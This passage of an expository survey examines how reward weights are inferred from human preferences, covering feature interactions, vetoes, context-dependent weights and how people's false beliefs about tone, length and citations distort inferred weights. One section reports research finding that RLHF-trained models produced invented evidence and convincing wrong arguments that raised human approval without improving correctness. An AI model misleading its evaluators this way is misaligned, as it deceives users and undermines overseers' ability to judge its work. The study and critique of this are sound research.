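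The fitted weights also depend on which answers the person saw, even though the person treats the two features alike. If correct but long answers are four times as common as each of the other kinds, the weights become 0.38 for correctness and 0.62 for brevity, because most of the correct answers are then worth nothing to the person. If brief but wrong answers are the common kind instead, the two weights swap.

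Kitch and Shah prove that this can happen even when the ratings contain no noise, and that it can make the less important of two features appear more important. They apply the result to an earlier study in which experts judged proposals for novelty and feasibility. That study concluded from regression weights that experts in only one of the relevant fields put more weight on novelty than experts in both fields did. Kitch and Shah show that the same weights could arise even if the opposite were true.

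### Interactions

For the person with the phone, correctness and brevity *interact*, meaning that the value of one depends on the level of the other. The standard fix is to add their product as a third feature. With weights of 0 on correctness, 0 on brevity and 1 on their product, the weighted sum exactly matches the value of all four answers.

The cost is that a weight no longer shows what its feature is worth. Correctness has a weight of 0 here, but in a brief answer it is worth 1. The weights also come to depend on where each scale starts. If the scores run from −0.5 to 0.5 instead of from 0 to 1, the same preferences require weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, because

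$$(c + 0.5)(b + 0.5) = cb + 0.5\,c + 0.5\,b + 0.25.$$

In a plain weighted sum, adding a constant to every score on a feature doesn't change the weights, so researchers routinely shift scores to a mean of zero. When the model includes interactions between features, the same shift can change whether correctness appears to matter by itself.

The list of products also grows quickly with the number of features. Ten features have 45 pairs, and the 89 active items in Gaebler and colleagues' rubric have 3,916. Even a complete list may not be enough. Kitch and Shah prove that no model of this kind closely approximates some preferences in which a higher score never hurts, even if the model puts each feature on its own curved scale.

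Bouyssou and Pirlot report that many decision analysts instead blame failures of independence on a badly chosen list of features. For example, someone who likes pizza but not two days in a row cares about variety, so variety should be a feature. For the person with the phone, a single feature called "readable at a glance and correct" would replace two features and their product. Its weight would be easy to interpret, but nobody could tell from a low score whether the response was hard to read at a glance, incorrect, or both.

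*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) keeps the separate criteria and, for each query, builds a graph of how they depend on each other. It adjusts the criteria's scores according to the graph before adding them up. To understand a reward, a reader needs the graph for that query as well as the weights.

### Vetoes and thresholds

Some failures are serious enough that strengths elsewhere should not make up for them. If a medical answer omits the advice to call an ambulance, for example, no amount of other good advice makes up for it. When all features are yes-or-no, a weighted sum can respect this priority by giving the essential feature more weight than all the others combined. This doesn't work with graded features, because gains on the others can still outweigh a small enough loss on the essential one.

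Rubrics rarely use such extreme weights. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested edited medical answers and found that naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A correct decision about urgency may add as much to the reward as a reminder to drink water, even though the reminder is far easier to produce.

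The study's fix gives credit only when a model meets every criterion in a group, so the benefit of learning one criterion depends on how often the model meets the others. Suppose a group has three independent criteria. If a model meets each of the first two 90% of the time, learning to meet the third adds an average of 81% of the group's weight to its reward. If it meets each of them only 30% of the time, learning the third adds 9%. When the criteria were grouped without changing their wording, naming an item no longer increased the reward. But credit from one group can still make up for failure in another, and a single verdict per group doesn't show which criterion the model failed.

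*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) applies a veto to the whole answer:

$$\text{reward} = m \cdot \sum_k w_k s_k .$$

Here $s_k$ is the score on criterion $k$, from 0 to 1. The multiplier $m$ is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5 or if two or more are only partly satisfied, and 1 otherwise. A second multiplier does the same for faults of format, such as endless repetition. A reader can understand this rule, but has to read the list of essential criteria before the weights, because the weight on an essential criterion greatly understates its importance. The multiplier also magnifies scoring errors, since a grader who gives an essential criterion 0.49 instead of 0.5 reduces the whole reward to 0. An answer that just misses the threshold gets no more reward than a very bad one.

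Thresholds within a single feature are easier to handle. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the public about which of two patients should get a kidney. Ten used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature. Some cared whether a patient had dependants but not how many. Others counted time on the waiting list only after about five years, having heard that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average. A few wanted to use certain features only to break ties.

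A feature such as "has waited more than five years" fits into a weighted sum and is as readable as the original. But people put the threshold in different places, so a shared feature set needs several versions of the same feature. A tie-breaker is harder to represent, because it should count only when everything else is about equal. These findings also come from people's own accounts of how they decide, which may differ from how they choose.

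*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) combines a weighted sum with a language model. The language model receives a person's earlier comparisons and explanations, and the weights fitted to them. It is instructed to treat the weighted sum as a strong starting point, but to overrule it when the person's explanations or past choices point to a threshold or a strict priority, especially if the sum barely favours one option. The weights can still be read directly, but the exceptions cannot, because they depend on the language model's judgement.

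### Weights that change with the prompt

Brevity may matter a lot in a reply about film trivia and not at all in a reply about drug doses. Suppose its weight is 2 for half of all prompts and 0 for the other half. When two answers differ only in brevity, by one unit, the person picks the briefer one 88% of the time on the first kind of prompt and 50% of the time on the second. If a learner pools these choices, the briefer answer wins 69% of the time, and the learner infers a weight of 0.8, which is wrong for both kinds of prompt.

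One fix is to let the weights depend on the context. Sun and colleagues use a simple version, a selector that turns each rule on or off depending on whether it is relevant to the prompt. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) instead adjusts the features to the context and keeps the weights fixed. For example, a robot's distance from a stove might count only when the stove is hot, while the trade-off between safety and speed stays the same. The experiments simulated people whose rewards were weighted sums of adjusted features, so they show that the method can learn such preferences but not how common they are.

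Adding context makes the reward longer to read and harder to learn. Three features and ten kinds of prompt require 30 weights. Someone also has to decide which differences between prompts matter, and if they miss one, the weights will again be averages that fit nobody. Time can also act as a context. Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 people, and 4 of them changed their opinions during the conversation.

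### Any reward is linear in some feature set

Each of these repairs makes the weighted sum work by changing the features. This suggests an objection to calling additivity an assumption, because with the right features every reward is a weighted sum. Lang and Forré show that one feature is enough. They call it "goodness", define its strength as the value of the answer, and give it a weight of 1. The sum is then correct whatever the person's preferences are.

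Such a feature set is useless because the learner would already need to know the reward to score an answer's goodness. Lang and Forré therefore add two conditions, which they describe as philosophical assumptions outside their mathematics. The first is that the features, and what people believe about them, must be easier to know than the reward. The second is that the reward must be easy to work out from that knowledge and the person's feedback.

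The second condition rules out the opposite extreme, in which every possible combination of features counts as a separate feature. For the person with the phone, that would mean four features, with weights of 0, 0, 0 and 1. Ten yes-or-no features would produce 1,024 combinations, each with a weight to learn. Everything a learner needs to know would then be in the weights, rather than in the feature as it is with goodness.

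Most repairs fall between these extremes. The product of correctness and brevity is as easy to score as its two parts. "An appropriate amount of detail for this user" is much closer to goodness, because a grader has to know what the user wants before scoring it. A rough check is whether people with different preferences would give an answer the same score on the feature. They can agree on how long an answer is but disagree about whether it is too long. The premise is therefore a substantive claim only for a particular list of features that someone can score without already knowing the reward.

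### How much accuracy a weighted sum loses

The most direct evidence comes from Kitch and Shah, who compare linear regression with a flexible method that assumes only that a higher score on a criterion never lowers the overall rating. In their data, the same person gives both the criterion scores and the overall rating, so a separate scorer's mistakes can't explain the result.

On Tripadvisor, the flexible method reduced prediction error by 8% to 12%. Most of the remaining error was noise that no such method could remove. The flexible method reduced the avoidable error by 54% to 69%. Kitch and Shah conclude that a weighted sum may be good enough for predicting noisy ratings but is a considerably worse description of what travellers care about.

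The departure from fixed weights was larger in 75,859 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Reviewers scored each paper's soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4 and gave an overall rating from 0 to 10. One more point on a criterion added about 0.4 to the overall rating when the other criteria were at 1 or 2, and about 1.2 when they were at 3 or 4. Kitch and Shah compared models ranging from fully flexible to fully linear, and the fully linear one predicted held-out reviews worst. The criteria may interact in reviewers' minds, or reviewers may add up the criteria and then use the top of the rating scale more generously. In the second case, a sum with fixed weights would still rank the papers in the same order.

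In simulations where an item was only as good as its weakest criterion, the linear model stopped improving at around 400 ratings. With 50 ratings, its error was 1.2 times the flexible method's, and with 1,000 ratings it was more than 13 times.

Other comparisons provide less evidence about whether features add up. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) found that learned ways of combining ten judges' scores predicted human preferences better than fixed rules. But its linear regressions used only the judges' average or the best single judge, so it did not test a weighted sum of all ten.

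Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, show why a gap between named features and a neural model is hard to interpret. They collected 2.8 million texts with records of their reception, such as votes, prizes and editors' decisions, and searched for criteria that predict these outcomes. They then trained a transformer, which can represent interactions and thresholds, to combine the scores on these criteria. It still predicted less well than a model that was also given the full text. By their estimate, criteria that can be put into words account for at least 85% of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and for 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. These losses can't result from adding the scores, because the transformer was not limited to addition. So when the named features of Movva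 and colleagues predict choices less well than a neural model, much of the shortfall may come from what the features leave out.

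## What people believe about the features they judge

The fourth premise is that people see the features at their true strengths. But people who compare outputs also have beliefs about what a feature indicates, what they themselves prefer and what the AI will do next. Any of these beliefs can be false, and the consequences depend on which one is false.

### Four kinds of belief

Suppose someone compares two answers from a chatbot, one with five citations and one with none. They form a belief about *presence*, or how strongly each feature appears in each answer. If they overestimate how correct the cited answer is, they may choose it for that reason. But the learner is given the real correctness scores, so it has to attribute the choice to something other than correctness.

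People also have beliefs about *indication*, meaning what a feature is a sign of or leads to. Someone may count an answer's citations accurately but like them only because they suggest that evidence supports the answer. The learner will then infer a positive weight on citations, which would shrink if the person found out that the sources had nothing to do with the claims. False beliefs about presence often come from beliefs about indication, because someone who can't check whether an answer is correct has to judge it by signs.

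People also have beliefs about their own weights, for example that they care twice as much about correctness as about brevity. Mistakes in these beliefs don't harm a method that learns only from choices, but they matter when a developer asks people what they care about or whether the inferred weights look right.

Beliefs about the AI's abilities matter most when the output is part of a longer behaviour. Someone watching a robot carry a full glass quickly across a room may object only because they expect it to spill the water. If the robot never spills, the learner will wrongly infer that the person dislikes speed itself.

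### What makes a belief about a feature true

Beliefs about an answer's length are easy to check because a program can count the words. To check beliefs about correctness, researchers usually compare them with more careful judgements. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, and treated the decision of three to five readers with no time limit as the truth. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) checked 300 outputs themselves and treated their verdicts as a useful estimate of the true error rates.

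People can disagree about a clearly defined feature when it is hard to check. When Hosking and colleagues had crowdworkers look for errors in the same outputs, agreement was 0.94 (out of 1) on whether a response refused the request but only 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error. Factual errors are no vaguer than refusals, but they take more effort to check.

Helpfulness depends on the user, so two people can disagree about whether a terse answer is helpful and both be right. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked three experts to compare 100 pairs of answers that users had already voted on. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the disagreement may come from users' mistakes, but some must come from the experts not knowing what the users wanted.

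A belief about helpfulness can be false only if "helpful" means something the user could later discover, such as whether the instructions got the printer working. If it only means that the user liked the answer, the user can't be wrong, and the feature is just another name for the reward, like Lang and Forré's "goodness".

John Wentworth raised a deeper difficulty in a 2020 essay, *The Pointers Problem*. Wentworth argues that people's values are about *latent variables* in their own models of the world, things they must infer because they can't observe them directly, such as whether a friend is happy. They want the thing itself, and their estimate of it matters only as a guide. For example, someone who asks for a correct answer wants it to be correct, not just to be convinced that it is. But the person's own concepts define what they want, and an AI's model of the world may contain nothing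 that corresponds to those concepts.

Suppose someone wants health advice "backed by research". An AI's model of the scientific literature might represent sample sizes, journals and repeat experiments, but have no single quantity that matches the person's idea. Several combinations of these would give the same result in familiar cases but different results for, say, a famous study that nobody has managed to repeat. Some concepts match nothing at all. If a person values advice that suits their star sign, there is no true degree of suitability for them to misjudge.

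Naming a feature doesn't remove this problem, since the person judging an output and the scorer may apply the name differently. When the person's belief about a feature such as "backed by research" differs from the score, the person may be mistaken, the score may be wrong, or the two may be measuring different things. A rough test is to show the person the evidence. If they change their mind about the output, they were mistaken. If they say this isn't what they meant by "backed by research", the scorer is measuring something different. The test works only with evidence the person can follow.

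In some of the pairs that Hosking and colleagues showed annotators, one response answered a completely different prompt. Such a response is irrelevant but no less factual, and the instructions told annotators to judge the facts regardless of the request. Annotators still marked these responses as less factual. The researchers suspect that people formed a bad first impression and let it affect their other judgments. But some annotators may instead have understood "factually incorrect" to include a wrong answer to the question.

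### Assertive, long and persuasive answers

Hosking and colleagues tested whether tone changes what people believe about the facts. They gave language models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure. Crowdworkers then looked for errors in the responses and could use Wikipedia or Google. The figures below are the shares of responses, excluding refusals, marked as containing a factual error.

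| Tone | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the style where the researchers found the most. The researchers' figures, in the right-hand column, are less certain because they come from 300 outputs across five styles, or about 60 each, so the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could be chance. The researchers also noted that unsure responses tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The crowdworkers' figures come from 1,500 outputs, and it is hard to see why more assertive responses would actually contain fewer errors when the researchers found no sign of this.

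In an earlier experiment with 900 outputs, the same researchers fitted a weighted sum of features to people's overall ratings. The features were errors that other annotators had marked. Refusals had the largest weight, and factual errors had a much smaller one. That small weight may reflect what people believed about the responses more than how much they value accuracy, because people can't mark down an error they haven't noticed.

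Length has a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues (2025) showed people a language model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, along with its explanations. People overestimated the answers' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. People's estimates improved when the researchers adjusted the explanations to reflect the model's confidence.

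Wen and colleagues tested whether training on human feedback would unintentionally teach language models to exploit people's mistakes. They trained small models on two tasks. In the first, a model answered questions about stories of around 5,000 tokens (word pieces) by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the second, it wrote programs. For the story questions, they used two reward models, one built from people's judgements of such arguments and the other from general votes comparing chatbots. They rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

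They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the models' outputs, without telling them which came from a trained model. The training raised people's approval of the outputs by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly changed how often the outputs were correct. The next table shows how often people approved the outputs on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

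| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward from judged arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward from chatbot votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People used their full three minutes on the stories with either model and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become careless. The trained model's invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments more consistent. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote.

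Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in how these models were trained. The training code cut the stories so short that, by their estimate, 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the stories, so they could reward an argument only for how correct it sounded. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

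Chandna and colleagues reran the story task with the chatbot-vote reward, a newer model and the full text. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the text again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the change of model or other adjustments probably explain part of the difference. They didn't repeat the experiment with human judges. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already led products trained on users' reactions to mislead people.

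The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, but it has much less bearing on what the human judges did. They had the full story and a financial incentive to be right, and they still approved most of the wrong answers that came with a persuasive argument. So under realistic time pressure, people's beliefs about whether an answer is correct can be far from the truth, however the persuasive answers were produced.

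### More time and more research

People might correct their mistakes if they had more than three minutes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this with questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. They told participants that the AI was right most of the time but not always. It was right on 75% of the questions.

In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, then questioned an older chatbot, GPT-3.5, and answered again. The average probability they gave to the chatbot's answer rose from 53% to 81%. They moved less towards its wrong answers than towards its right ones, so they noticed some errors, often by getting it to contradict itself. But their final accuracy was 71%, lower than if they had accepted every answer the chatbot gave.

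In the second study, which allowed far more time, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each answer online. On average, the research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. The same happened in the second wave, when participants received a $15 bonus for most of the questions they got right. Their final accuracy was 73% to 74%, about the same as that of ten people who researched the questions without seeing an AI answer.

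Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and people may have grown more confident each time they confirmed one. The questions were also hard for non-specialists, and some of the evidence people found may itself have been misleading. In either case, the errors favour the AI's answer, so averaging over many judges will not cancel them out.

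In the first study, the researchers showed half the participants arguments for both options before the conversation. This didn't improve overall accuracy, but in an exploratory comparison it improved accuracy on questions where the AI was wrong. The second study instead tried a list of AI-written research questions, which had no such benefit.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found a similar pattern when people checked factual claims with AI help. People's average confidence in their wrong judgements was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The time they spent correlated only weakly with their accuracy (0.1).

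### What people take citations to mean

The best evidence on indication comes from *Search Arena*, a website where people asked two anonymous chatbots with web search their own questions and voted for the better answer. Miroyan and colleagues collected about 12,650 votes between March and May 2025. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model whose features were differences between the two answers, scaled to make the weights comparable. Longer answers did better (a weight of 0.33), and so did answers with more citations (0.21).

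The researchers then checked the citations in about 800 conversations. A language model split each answer into separate claims, read the web page cited for each one, and marked whether the page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones had a weight of 0.27. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

The researchers describe their evidence as purely correlational, so it can't confirm the obvious explanation, which is that people treat a citation as a sign of reliable information and rarely open the link. Answers with many irrelevant citations may also have had something else that users liked, such as more detail. Some "irrelevant" pages were on a related subject, so a reader who opened them might have found them useful. The language model that judged relevance will also have made mistakes, which would bring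 the two weights closer together.

An experiment could separate these explanations by telling some users which citations support their claims. If people like citations only as a sign of support, the weight on irrelevant ones should fall to about zero. If the weight doesn't change, people either like citations for their own sake or are responding to something that comes with them.

People can also be right about what a feature indicates. Users of *Search Arena* were less likely to choose answers that cited Wikipedia. When Miroyan and colleagues read some of the rejected answers, they found that Wikipedia's articles were often too broad for the question, or out of date for questions about recent events. In one example, the preferred answer to a question about sports news cited a news outlet's sports pages instead. The negative weight on Wikipedia therefore doesn't show that users dislike encyclopedias,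 and applying it to questions about medieval history might make the answers worse.

The same goes for length, whose weight was less than half as large for simple factual questions as for all questions together. Length may be a better sign of quality when someone asks for an analysis than when they ask for a date, or people may just want less detail about dates. The weight alone doesn't show whether length indicates something different for factual questions or people value it less.

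### How well people know their own weights

If choices can reflect false beliefs about the outputs, an alternative is to ask people directly what they value. That requires *self-insight*, which psychologists measure by comparing the weights people report with the weights inferred from their choices.

The best-known sceptics are Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), they describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their judgements and instead work out a plausible reason, much as an outside observer would.

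*Comparison of Bayesian and Regression Approaches to the Study of Information Processing in Judgment*, a 1971 review by Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, covers studies in which people judged many cases described by several cues. Researchers could use regression to estimate how much each cue had counted in these judgments. The judges also reported how important each cue had been, for instance by dividing 100 points among the cues. They consistently overestimated the importance of minor cues and underestimated how much they had relied on a few major ones.

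In *Introspective Access to Value-Based Multi-Attribute Choice Processes* (2025), Adam Morris, Molly Crockett and colleagues asked people to choose between options that differed in several attributes and then report how they had chosen. The weights people reported were considerably closer to those estimated from their choices than the older literature would suggest.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Nisbett and Wilson tested an influence that nobody would accept as a reason, while Morris and colleagues tested attributes that people were deliberately weighing. Judging a chatbot's answer involves both kinds of influence. A user may know how much they care about brevity but not realize that a confident tone affects them. Some of the errors that Slovic and Lichtenstein describe may also come from correlated cues or vague questions about "importance", rather than from poor self-insight.

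False beliefs about the outputs create a further problem for this line of research. The person who has a weight of 0 on assertive tone but mistakes assertive answers for correct ones will choose as if tone had a positive weight. If asked, they will say that tone doesn't matter to them. By the usual measure this is poor self-insight, although their answer describes their values accurately and the weight inferred from their choices doesn't. The shoppers, too, thought the pair on the right was better made and presumably placed no value on its position.

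A gap between the weights people report and the weights their choices reveal may therefore mean that they do not know what they value, or that they know it but misperceive the options. This makes self-reports more useful to developers than the sceptics' results suggest, because reports and choices can be wrong for different reasons. Explanations of single choices are ambiguous in the same way, including those that Movva and colleagues matched to learned features.

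### Asking which features drove a choice

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses people's explanations to learn a reward from fewer comparisons. People say which of two objects they prefer and describe the features that mattered. The method assumes that any feature they left out made no difference. Suppose someone prefers one mushroom to another because of its colour and shape. The method infers that they would still prefer it if the two mushrooms swapped weights, and adds that imaginary comparison to its data. Four unmentioned features allow 15 such swaps and combinations of swaps, so one answer can provide 16 comparisons, including the original.

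In simulations with six features, the method needed fewer comparisons than learning from choices alone, especially when only one feature mattered. It also did better when GPT-4 converted people's real descriptions of which flights to book into lists of relevant features.

The researchers then recruited 36 people for the mushroom task, in three groups of 12. One group only compared mushrooms, another also compared them feature by feature, and the last also described what mattered. The descriptions again led to more accurate rewards. People who gave descriptions didn't take significantly longer or feel significantly more frustrated than those who only compared mushrooms, though a moderate difference could easily go undetected with groups of 12. Those who compared every feature without giving descriptions took longer and found the task more frustrating.

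In this study, the researchers gave participants a reward function and taught them to calculate each mushroom's score from it, so everyone knew exactly which features mattered and by how much. In the flight descriptions, people also described preferences that researchers had assigned to them. The study therefore doesn't test how well people know which features drive their own judgments. Whether the method works as well when people describe their own preferences is an open question.

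When someone doesn't notice that tone affects their judgment of correctness, the rule about unmentioned features corrects one error and worsens another. Suppose they choose the assertive answer B over A and say they chose it for its correctness. The learner swaps the tones, treats B as still the preferred choice, and lowers its estimate of the weight on tone. That is an improvement, because this person doesn't value tone. But they are wrong that B is more correct, so the learner now has a stated preference for the lower level of correctness.

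Asking people about specific features can also change their overall ratings. Hosking and colleagues collected overall ratings from two groups, one of which had just checked the same outputs for a list of errors. That group's ratings correlated more strongly with almost every type of error. Checking may have helped people notice problems they would otherwise have missed, or it may have made the listed errors seem more important than they normally would.

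### What people believe the AI can do

People who judge part of a longer behaviour often have to imagine the rest. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The cliff road is better if the car drives perfectly, but it may be fatal if the car sometimes swerves. Someone who sees only the first part of each journey will choose according to how well they expect the car to drive.

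The researchers describe such choices with a version of the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(x \succ y) = \sigma\!\left(\alpha \sum_t \gamma^t A^{b}(x_t) - \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t A^{b}(y_t)\right).$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are two stretches of behaviour, and $b$ is how the person expects the AI to behave. The *advantage* $A^b(x_t)$ is how much better taking step $x_t$ is than doing what the person expects at that point, assuming the AI behaves as expected afterwards. $\gamma$ is the discount, and $\alpha$ is the inverse temperature.

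A simple case shows why $b$ matters. A safe step leads to a result worth 0, while a risky step leads to a situation where the AI will either win or lose the same amount. The risky step is worth taking only if the AI will win more than half the time. A person who overrates the AI will prefer the risky step and teach the AI to take a gamble it usually loses, while a person who underrates it will teach it to give up gains it could have had.

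It may seem that people should always judge by what a perfect AI would do. Dandekar and colleagues argue that this is right only if the AI can become perfect. Their ideal is whichever belief leads to the best behaviour that training could produce from that set of comparisons. They then prove a limit on the harm from a mistaken belief. If the person is wrong by $\delta$ about the long-run value of one action in one situation, then

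$$J_{\text{mistaken}} \geq J_{\text{ideal}} - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma},$$

where $J$ is the average total reward the AI earns after training.

The mistake can change the AI's behaviour only in that one situation, and each time the situation arises, the wrong action loses at most $\delta$. Even if it arises at every step, the discounted number of times is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the total loss is at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount of 0.9 and a mistake of 2, that is 20. The loss will be far smaller if the situation is rare. If the person is mistaken about several actions, $\delta$ is the largest mistake. The proof assumes that people compare single steps without noise and that the trained AI follows every preference exactly.

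The researchers also simulated a less tidy case, in which an agent crossed a grid to reach a goal with a reward of 200. Two cliff squares each carried a penalty of 200, and each remaining square carried a penalty of 1. The agent acted at random some of the time. Simulated labellers gave preferences suited to an agent with a particular level of randomness, which could differ from the real agent's level. The table shows the average reward after training.

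| Randomness the labeller assumed | Real randomness 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9 | 3.1 | −4.1 | −8.5 |
| 0.1 | 3.5 | 1.5 | −4.9 | −10.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | −0.9 | −3.7 | −8.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | −0.3 | −4.1 | −7.4 |

An accurate belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception was the column with a real randomness of 0.1, where labellers who assumed a perfect agent did better than those who were right. With more randomness, assuming a perfect agent gave worse results than an accurate belief, because the agent learned to walk close to the cliff and often fell off. But the differences there are fairly small, and the results don't get steadily worse as the belief moves away from the truth.

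The researchers also tested whether real people's beliefs about an AI affect their choices. They divided 259 people recruited online into three groups. One group first watched a simulated self-driving car drive safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips that all showed legal driving. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously.

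The researchers removed people who failed attention checks and evened out the groups, leaving 46 people in each. They analysed only the answers people gave with extreme confidence. People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). If we randomly paired people from these two groups, the person who had seen the crash would be the more cautious one about 31 percentage points more often than the other person would. The researchers call this a small effect. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so it is unclear whether the crash made people more cautious, the safe drive made them less so, or both.

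The videos may also have changed more than participants' beliefs about the car. GPT-4 rated their written comments on the car as more negative after the crash, which suggests that their beliefs about its abilities had changed. But watching a crash may also make people give more weight to safety, whatever they think of the car. Either change would lead people to choose the cautious clip more often, so a learner that sees only the choices can't distinguish between them.

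## How false beliefs distort the inferred weights

People choose between outputs based on how strong they believe each feature is, but the learner fits its weights to the features' true strengths. When the believed and true strengths differ, the learned weights can predict every choice correctly and still differ from the person's own weights.

### From beliefs to weights

Take the person with weights of 2 on correctness, 1 on brevity and 0 on assertive tone. Suppose they see brevity and tone accurately but judge correctness partly by tone, so that

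$$\text{believed correctness} = 0.6 \times \text{correctness} + 0.4 \times \text{assertiveness}.$$

The crowdworkers who reported the fewest factual errors in the most authoritative answers suggest that such a mixture is realistic, although these two numbers are invented. A matrix $M$ can hold all three beliefs, with a row for each belief and a column for each true strength. If $g(x)$ is the list of believed strengths, then

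$$g(x) = M f(x), \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0 & 0.4 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The person applies their weights to what they believe, so the output seems to them to be worth

$$w \cdot g(x) = w \cdot M f(x) = (M^{\top} w) \cdot f(x),$$

where $M^{\top}$ is $M$ with its rows and columns swapped. The last expression is a weighted sum of the true strengths, with weights $M^{\top} w$. Someone with weights $w$ and these false beliefs therefore makes the same choices, with the same frequencies, as someone with weights $M^{\top} w$ who sees everything accurately. A learner that assumes accurate perception will infer $M^{\top} w$.

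The inferred weight on a feature is a sum over the person's beliefs. Each term is how much one unit of the feature raises a belief, multiplied by the person's weight on whatever that belief is about. One unit of tone raises believed correctness by 0.4, which is worth 0.8 to this person, and raises believed tone by 1, which is worth nothing. One unit of correctness raises believed correctness by only 0.6, which is worth 1.2. The inferred weights are therefore (1.2, 1, 0.8) instead of the person's actual weights, (2, 1, 0).

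| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| True correctness | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Believed correctness | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| True value | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Value under the inferred weights | 1.44 | 2.12 |

A is the better answer, but the person picks it only about 34% of the time, compared with 55% if they saw both answers accurately. Anyone reading the inferred weights would think this person would give up 0.1 of correctness for 0.15 of assertiveness, when the person would actually give up none.

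More data won't remove the error that false beliefs cause in the inferred weights. Testing the weights on new choices won't reveal it either, because they predict the person's choices as well as any weights could. If the person misjudges every option by the same amount, the weights are unaffected, because the mistake cancels out of every comparison.

Lang and Forré describe the same problem without assuming that beliefs follow a matrix. They show that a learner that treats believed strengths as true ones infers the value that outputs appear to have, which they call the observation return function. The matrix covers the special case in which this apparent value is a weighted sum of the same features. The inferred reward is then as easy to read as a correct one, but reading it doesn't reveal that the 0.8 on tone is a mistake.

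### Unseen, half-seen, confused and reversed features

Different false beliefs about correctness lead to different errors in the weights, even though the person's own weights stay at (2, 1, 0).

| How the person sees correctness | Believed correctness | Inferred weights |
|---|---|---|
| Accurately | correctness | (2, 1, 0) |
| Not at all | the same for every answer | (0, 1, 0) |
| By half | 0.5 × correctness | (1, 1, 0) |
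| Partly confused with tone | 0.6 × correctness + 0.4 × tone | (1.2, 1, 0.8) |
| Fully confused with tone | tone | (0, 1, 2) |
| Reversed | 1 − correctness | (−2, 1, 0) |

A bug that no test reveals is an unseen feature, and its inferred weight is zero however much the person hates bugs. An inferred weight can also have the wrong sign, as can happen on questions about popular myths, where the myth seems right to most people and the true answer seems wrong. A reward learned from such questions would penalise correct answers.

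Misjudging a feature doesn't distort the inferred weights if the person gives that feature no weight. For example, someone who gives no weight to assertiveness could be completely wrong about how assertive an answer is and still make the same choices, as long as the error didn't affect their other beliefs.

Errors can also hide real preferences. Suppose someone dislikes assertive answers, with a weight of −0.8 on tone, but also mistakes assertiveness for correctness in the proportions above. The two effects cancel, so the inferred weight on tone is zero. A developer would wrongly conclude that tone doesn't matter to this person.

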